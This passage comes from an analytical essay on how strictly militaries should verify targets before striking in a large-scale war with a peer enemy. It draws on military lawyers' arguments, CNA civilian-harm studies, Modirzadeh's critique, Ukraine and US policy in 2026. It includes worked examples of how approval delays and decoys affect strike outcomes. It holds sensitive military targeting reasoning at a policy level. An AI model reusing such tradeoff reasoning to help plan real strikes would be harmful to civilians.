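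Six commanders in one exercise are too few to show how common the habit is. Colonel Ryan Dowdy, who headed the Army's national security law division, warned of the opposite problem in Articles of War's *Multi-Domain Operations* (2024). He said some leaders had heard that a peer war would bring looser policies and were overcorrecting by applying the law itself too loosely.

In Pede's account of the law, soldiers may shoot enemy troops on sight only after positively identifying them, and commanders must still weigh the harm to civilians. Pede also describes a very short check that worked well. In Mogadishu in 1993, Somali militants ambushed an American convoy amid a crowd, and a brigade commander ordered helicopters to fire. Pede interrupted, saying "But, Sir", and the commander told the crews to fire warning shots into a wall instead. The crowd scattered, and the convoy returned with no casualties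 on either side.

### Major Casey and the separate reasons for looser checks

Milford Beagle, a retired lieutenant general, made a similar case with Berger and Einhorn in the January 2025 article *Lethal Force, Risk and LSCO*. It features a Major Casey, who hesitates over a lawful strike when communications are down. SWCS, the US Army's special warfare school, quotes Beagle as saying that the scale and violence of such a war will require permissive rules of engagement.

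Losing communications is a good reason to change who approves a strike. Blank (2025), in *The Law of Armed Conflict*, expects a capable enemy to make satellite navigation and communications a main target. Suppose an artillery unit is out of contact half the time, in outages that average two hours, and enemy launchers stay in place for 30 minutes on average. Of every 100 launchers the unit finds, 50 will appear while the link is down. If the unit must wait for headquarters, only about 10 of those 50 will still be there when the link returns. If an officer on the spot may approve the strike after a five-minute check, about 42 will still be there.

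Letting the local officer decide therefore keeps about 32 more launchers available as targets. Dropping the five-minute check as well would add only 8. The force can get most of the benefit by moving the decision, without identifying targets less carefully.

Asking for permission by radio can also put the sender in danger. A 2026 field artillery bulletin on DVIDS, the US military's media service, proposes training leaders to apply the law themselves so that target details can go straight from the sensor to the gun. Units would then not have to radio the lawyer at the command post, and the bulletin's stated aims include helping units survive. Dowdy expects commanders to work from scattered posts, often without a lawyer beside them, and argues that the law does not require one to be present. Analysts could still identify targets in the same way.

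Scale is a different problem, because a senior officer cannot read every folder if 1,000 nominations arrive in a day. The force can hire reviewers, let junior officers approve more strikes, or approve a class of targets in advance, all without requiring a commander to accept weaker evidence that a vehicle is a tank.

Fleeting targets sometimes require looser checks, because a launcher may leave before a second sensor can look at it. Scarce surveillance can also require them, where air defences shoot down the drones that would otherwise have watched a building for hours.

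The last reason is that the stakes are higher. Pede argues that an insurgent who escapes can be found another day, while hesitation in a war for national survival can lose the war. Higher stakes do make delay more harmful when missiles are plentiful and the targets are about to move, but they also make mistakes more harmful, such as firing at a decoy when missiles are scarce. Critics writing for War on the Rocks add that humanitarian concerns also carry more weight in a large war because more civilians are at risk.

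### Evidence that better identification helps the attacker

The most detailed evidence against looser checks comes from *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024), a Pentagon study by CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military. The study drew on more than 2,000 cases of civilian harm from the previous two decades. In about half of them, forces had mistaken civilians or civilian objects for a military target, and in the rest, civilians were near a real target.

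A force that makes the first kind of mistake may also miss the enemy it was looking for, so preventing the mistake can help both civilians and the attacker. The researchers tested this idea with records of special operations in Afghanistan, where success usually meant killing or capturing a particular person. As these units adopted more measures to protect civilians over several years, the rate of civilian harm fell and the rate of successful missions rose.

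That is good evidence that care and success can go together, but it doesn't show one caused the other. The units were presumably gaining experience and better intelligence over those years. They also hunted individuals, and a force that must find one man in a village depends much more on careful identification than a force that sees 30 tanks in a field.

Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that all their cases of civilian harm come from low-intensity wars. To partly make up for this, they also examined friendly fire during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and in exercises that simulated intense combat. In both low-intensity and high-intensity war, friendly fire had many of the same causes as civilian harm. So in a peer war, checking a target's identity could also protect friendly troops, who may be moving quickly and unable to report their positions.

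One common cause was poor communication, where somebodyknew a detail that would have stopped the strike but the people carrying it out often did not. Lost links would make this worse. An officer who can decide alone is faster, but is less likely to hear that a friendly patrol has entered the building. Headquarters could send out updated maps of friendly troops, schools and hospitals whenever a link is available, instead of waiting for a unit to ask.

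The study offers less support for checks in the other half of cases. If analysts have correctly identified a headquarters and civilians live next door, waiting for the civilians to leave may save their lives but will not make the headquarters a better target. Lewis and colleagues accept that commanders must sometimes choose between protecting civilians and achieving an attack's aim. They argue only that, over many operations, the two goals conflict less than officers assume.

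A year later, Karlshoej-Pedersen, Lewis and Dorsey (2025), in *Civilian harm mitigation in large-scale combat operations*, used the American experience to advise the British government. They report that measures to protect civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan did not appear to reduce mission effectiveness or increase friendly casualties. Lewis was also the lead author of the CNA study, so the two reports are not independent evidence. The three authors also concede that the speed and scale of a peer war would make it harder to learn from mistakes during the fighting, and they suggest that armies rehearse and adapt beforehand.

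Sahr Muhammedally and Dan Mahanty, who also want to keep strong protections for civilians in future wars, draw on the battles for Mosul and Raqqa, which US-backed forces took from Islamic State in 2017. These battles resemble urban fighting in a peer war more than a raid in Afghanistan does, because the defenders had dug in and the attackers used heavy firepower. But Islamic State could not jam satellites or threaten American airbases, so the attackers had far more time and surveillance than they would have against China.

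In the 2020 speech, Pede used Mosul to argue the opposite. Pede said that precision weapons suit individual targets, but that clearing a city house by house using only precision weapons would prolong the battle and kill more people on all sides. Even if Pede is right about which weapons to use, an attacker with heavier weapons still needs to know which buildings the enemy holds, and a mistake with a heavier weapon will usually do more damage.

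The wider campaign against Islamic State also shows that counting civilian casualties does not by itself reduce them. According to Karlshoej-Pedersen and colleagues, the coalition had a team to collect and verify reports of civilian harm, but when the rate of harm rose, commanders did not adjust their operations to reduce it. In 2015 a Dutch aircraft bombed a car-bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija. The explosives inside blew up, killing at least 70 civilians and destroying much of the neighbourhood. The factory was a real target, so checking its identity would not have prevented the deaths. Planners needed a better estimate of what would happen when it exploded, and they could have made one beforehand because the factory was a fixed target.

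### Modirzadeh's analysis of the lawyers' project

Modirzadeh, a Harvard law professor, read the movement's publications and talked to current and former military lawyers from the United States and allied countries. Modirzadeh calls their work "LSCO lawyering", after the military's abbreviation for large-scale combat operations. In this account, the lawyers act in good faith and want to keep the law of war, including its bans on torture and on mistreating prisoners. But they want to reduce the targeting rules to a minimum, treat further protections as optional policy and leave more to commanders' judgement. Modirzadeh concludes that their reading of the law would permit far more death and destruction than those of many other states and the ICRC.

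In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including an aid worker and seven children, after US forces mistook water containers in a car for explosives. They had watched the car for a long time and followed several procedures to confirm the target, so long checks can fail too. After a New York Times investigation, the Pentagon admitted the mistake and reviewed its procedures. Modirzadeh expects that under the new approach, commanders would no longer assume that such layers of verification were necessary, and the public might hear less about errors.

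In the article, Modirzadeh answers eight objections. The most direct one from military lawyers is that they are only restoring the distinction between law and policy. Modirzadeh replies that a modest-sounding message can have large effects once it enters training and doctrine. Other objections are that such arguments recur whenever a new kind of war is expected, and that the movement is a small group doing prudent planning. Modirzadeh accepts that many of the ideas are old, but thinks the institutional support for them is new and has grown quickly since 2023.

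Some critics say the treaties are too settled for any of this to matter. Modirzadeh replies that targeting rules depend heavily on judgement, so practice can change while the text stays the same. Others think a war with China is unlikely, but Modirzadeh answers that the arguments already affect how officers learn and apply the law. Modirzadeh sees some truth in the objection that the project is an instrument of American power. To the objection that it is a purely American concern, Modirzadeh responds that other armies may also welcome the extra flexibility. The last objection is that a minimal reading of the law is better than none while the Pentagon's leaders are hostile to legal limits. Modirzadeh thinks that hostility makes the debate more urgent.

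The analysis takes no side on which legal reading is correct, and it does not measure whether looser checks win battles. It does identify a risk that the military argument tends to leave out, which is that habits from a peer war could spread to other wars. Mark Lattimer, who heads the Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights, makes this point in Articles of War's *Challenging Common Assumptions About Civilian Protection in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (2026). He thinks the United States is very likely to go on fighting insurgents, as it has in Somalia and Yemen. Pede worries about officers who bring counterinsurgency habits to a peer war. An officer who trains for a peer war could make the reverse mistake in Somalia, and is more likely to be sent there than to a peer war.

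### Which targets need less checking, and which need more

Peer war differs from counterinsurgency in several ways that affect checks, and they do not all point in the same direction.

| Feature of a peer war | Effect on checks | Targets most affected |
|---|---|---|
| More plainly military equipment | Lighter | Tanks, guns and warships away from civilians |
| Targets that fire and move | Lighter | Artillery and rocket launchers |
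| Lost communications | Local approval, same identification | Anything a cut-off unit finds |
| More decoys | Heavier, but still fast | Launchers, aircraft and air defences |
| Scarce long-range missiles | Heavier | Targets deep in enemy territory |
| Dense cities | Heavier | Buildings and people |
| Equipment and places new to the AI | Heavier at first | Anything the software nominates |
| Risk of escalation | Heavier | Nuclear forces and sites in the enemy's homeland |

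The case for a light check is strongest when the target is an enemy gun that has just fired. Radar can trace the shell back to the gun, and no civilian vehicle fires shells. In the Strauss Center's *AI and U.S. Army Counterfire Under the Law of War*, Megan Ezekannagha argues that AI can both speed up the response to enemy artillery and improve the validation of targets, without any change in the law. Civilians may still live next to the gun, so a commander needs to check the surroundings quickly even when the target itself is certain.

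Decoys are harder to deal with, because the time spent exposing them also lets real launchers escape. Suppose 40 of every 100 nominated launchers are decoys. The real ones stay for 30 minutes on average, while the decoys don't move. Reviewers reject 5% of the real launchers, and crews fire only if something is still at the site. The force has 100 missiles and plenty of nominations.

| Check | Real launchers hit | Nominations needed |
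|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 100 |
| 10 minutes, catching 70% of decoys | 77 | about 190 |
| 1 hour, catching 70% of decoys | 39 | about 510 |
| 1 hour, catching 90% of decoys | 66 | about 850 |

A 10-minute check adds 17 hits. An hour-long check that catches the same share of decoys is worse than no check, because most of the real launchers have left by then, while the decoys remain. Even if the longer check catches 90% of decoys, the force does worse than with the 10-minute check and needs more than four times as many nominations. A drone that stays overhead can change this result, because if it sees a launcher drive away, the launcher is not an inflatable copy.

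How much verification targets need in a peer war depends partly on whether the enemy hides among civilians. Lewis and colleagues expect a peer enemy to spread its forces among civilians, use human shields and put military equipment in civilian facilities. Lattimer doubts that many commanders would run a large battle group from inside a civilian population, and thinks a peer war could harm fewer civilians than a counterinsurgency if armies fight away from cities. Both could be right about different targets. A tank brigade, which needs roads and fields, takes little verification. A command post or drone workshop can fit in a basement, and may need as much verification as the suspected weapons store on a shopping street.

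A peer war also increases the number of objects that might be considered military. The United States considers objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, including sources of money, to be lawful targets, although many of its allies disagree. In Afghanistan, it applied this view to drug laboratories. Lattimer asks what the view would mean in a war against a state, whose finances depend on the work and taxes of millions of civilians. If staff put power stations and factories in the same fast queue as tanks, the claim that targets in a peer war are easy to verify no longer holds.

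Software may be least reliable in the first days of a war, when commanders most want speed. It may have learned to recognize a vehicle from parade photographs when the real one is under a net in a forest. Commanders could check every nomination of a new target type at first and measure the errors. If 3 of the first 300 are wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 0.3% and 3%, and a commander might then move to spot checks for that type in that area. The spot checks have to continue because the enemy can change its camouflage the next week.

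The risk of escalation calls for slow approval even when the target's identity is certain. Some missile launchers can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, and destroying one might look to the enemy like the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. Examining the launcher more closely cannot settle how the enemy would interpret the strike. Those who want to push all approval down to junior officers overlook the role of rules of engagement in limiting escalation, which Konchak described in Articles of War.

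### What Ukraine shows

The war in Ukraine is the closest available example of a peer war with AI-aided targeting. People remain involved in many strikes, even though Ukrainian forces sometimes acted within seconds on possible targets American staff passed to them.

Small drones have since become the main weapon. Salinas and LeVay (2025), in *Military Revolutions from the Spanish Tercio to First-Person View Drones*, cite estimates that these drones cause 60% to 70% of casualties. Many are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into the target while watching through the drone's camera. If such a drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour towards a vehicle 10 kilometres away, the pilot has six minutes to look for signs of a mistake and turn away. This check adds no delay because it happens during the flight.

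The pilot's check is also limited. A pilot can see that a vehicle is a tank, but not whether a man entering a house is a soldier out of uniform. Jamming can cut the video before the flight ends, and if software then steers the last stretch, the pilot can't check the target during it. Software also misses many camouflaged targets at the front, and taking the pilot out of the decision would not help it find them.

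Quick checks are safer in Ukraine than they would be elsewhere because most of the front, which is about 1,000 kilometres long, runs through thinly populated countryside. Lattimer cites a UN estimate of about 15,000 civilian deaths, fewer than in the recent wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, compared with hundreds of thousands of deaths among soldiers. This supports the view that large wars need not kill more civilians than small ones. The estimate is little help in judging approval safeguards, because it counts civilians killed by both armies, including those killed in Russian strikes on cities and the energy grid.

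Ukraine's recapture of Kherson in 2022 is more relevant. Its government wanted to avoid mass civilian casualties, so its forces cut Russian supply lines and fought outside the city. They won a major victory under a political restriction that a commander might have expected to slow them down. This is only one battle, and the Russians had a river behind them, which made their supplies unusually easy to cut. But fighting outside the city also made targets quicker to verify, because a truck on a military supply route takes much less time to check than a building in a city centre.

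None of this shows how Ukrainian forces would have done with stricter or looser approval checks. Finding out would require comparing similar units under different rules and counting the targets that escaped and the weapons that hit decoys.

### US policy in late 2026

The Pentagon's leaders have gone further than most of the lawyers Modirzadeh describes. Pete Hegseth wrote in a 2024 book that "America should fight by its own rules". Soon after taking office in January 2025, he dismissed the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force without explanation, and the Pentagon moved to gut its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the main office for reducing civilian harm. Corn writes in *Making law of war training optional is a recipe for disaster* that the Army later made this training optional. That decision goes against the advice of Pede and Dowdy, who want officers to know the law well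 enough to act without a lawyer, and against the advice of their critics.

In early March 2026, days into the campaign against Iran, Hegseth disparaged "stupid rules of engagement". *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) points out that no competent military fights without such rules, and that orders and the law of war still bind US forces. He may have meant only rules that lawyers had made too complicated.

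It is hard to tell how much the rules themselves have changed. US forces have standing rules, which commanders adapt to each theatre and threat. Senior commanders can also permit lower ranks to use particular weapons or tactics, according to Just Security. The detailed versions are usually secret, so outsiders cannot tell from a speech in Washington who could approve a strike in Iran, or on what evidence.

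The cuts to civilian-harm work are easier to see. In January 2026, the United States missed a meeting of the international group on civilian harm for the first time, according to Lattimer, months before its absence in September.

These cuts do little to solve the problem that Pede described. The commanders in the 2020 exercise lost time because they asked headquarters for permission they already had. A clear order stating that they could return fire would have fixed that. An office that maps schools and hospitals before a war, or studies why forces misidentify targets, does not delay a strike on a launcher. Closing it saves salaries but leaves a worse map for an officer who has five minutes to decide and no link to headquarters.
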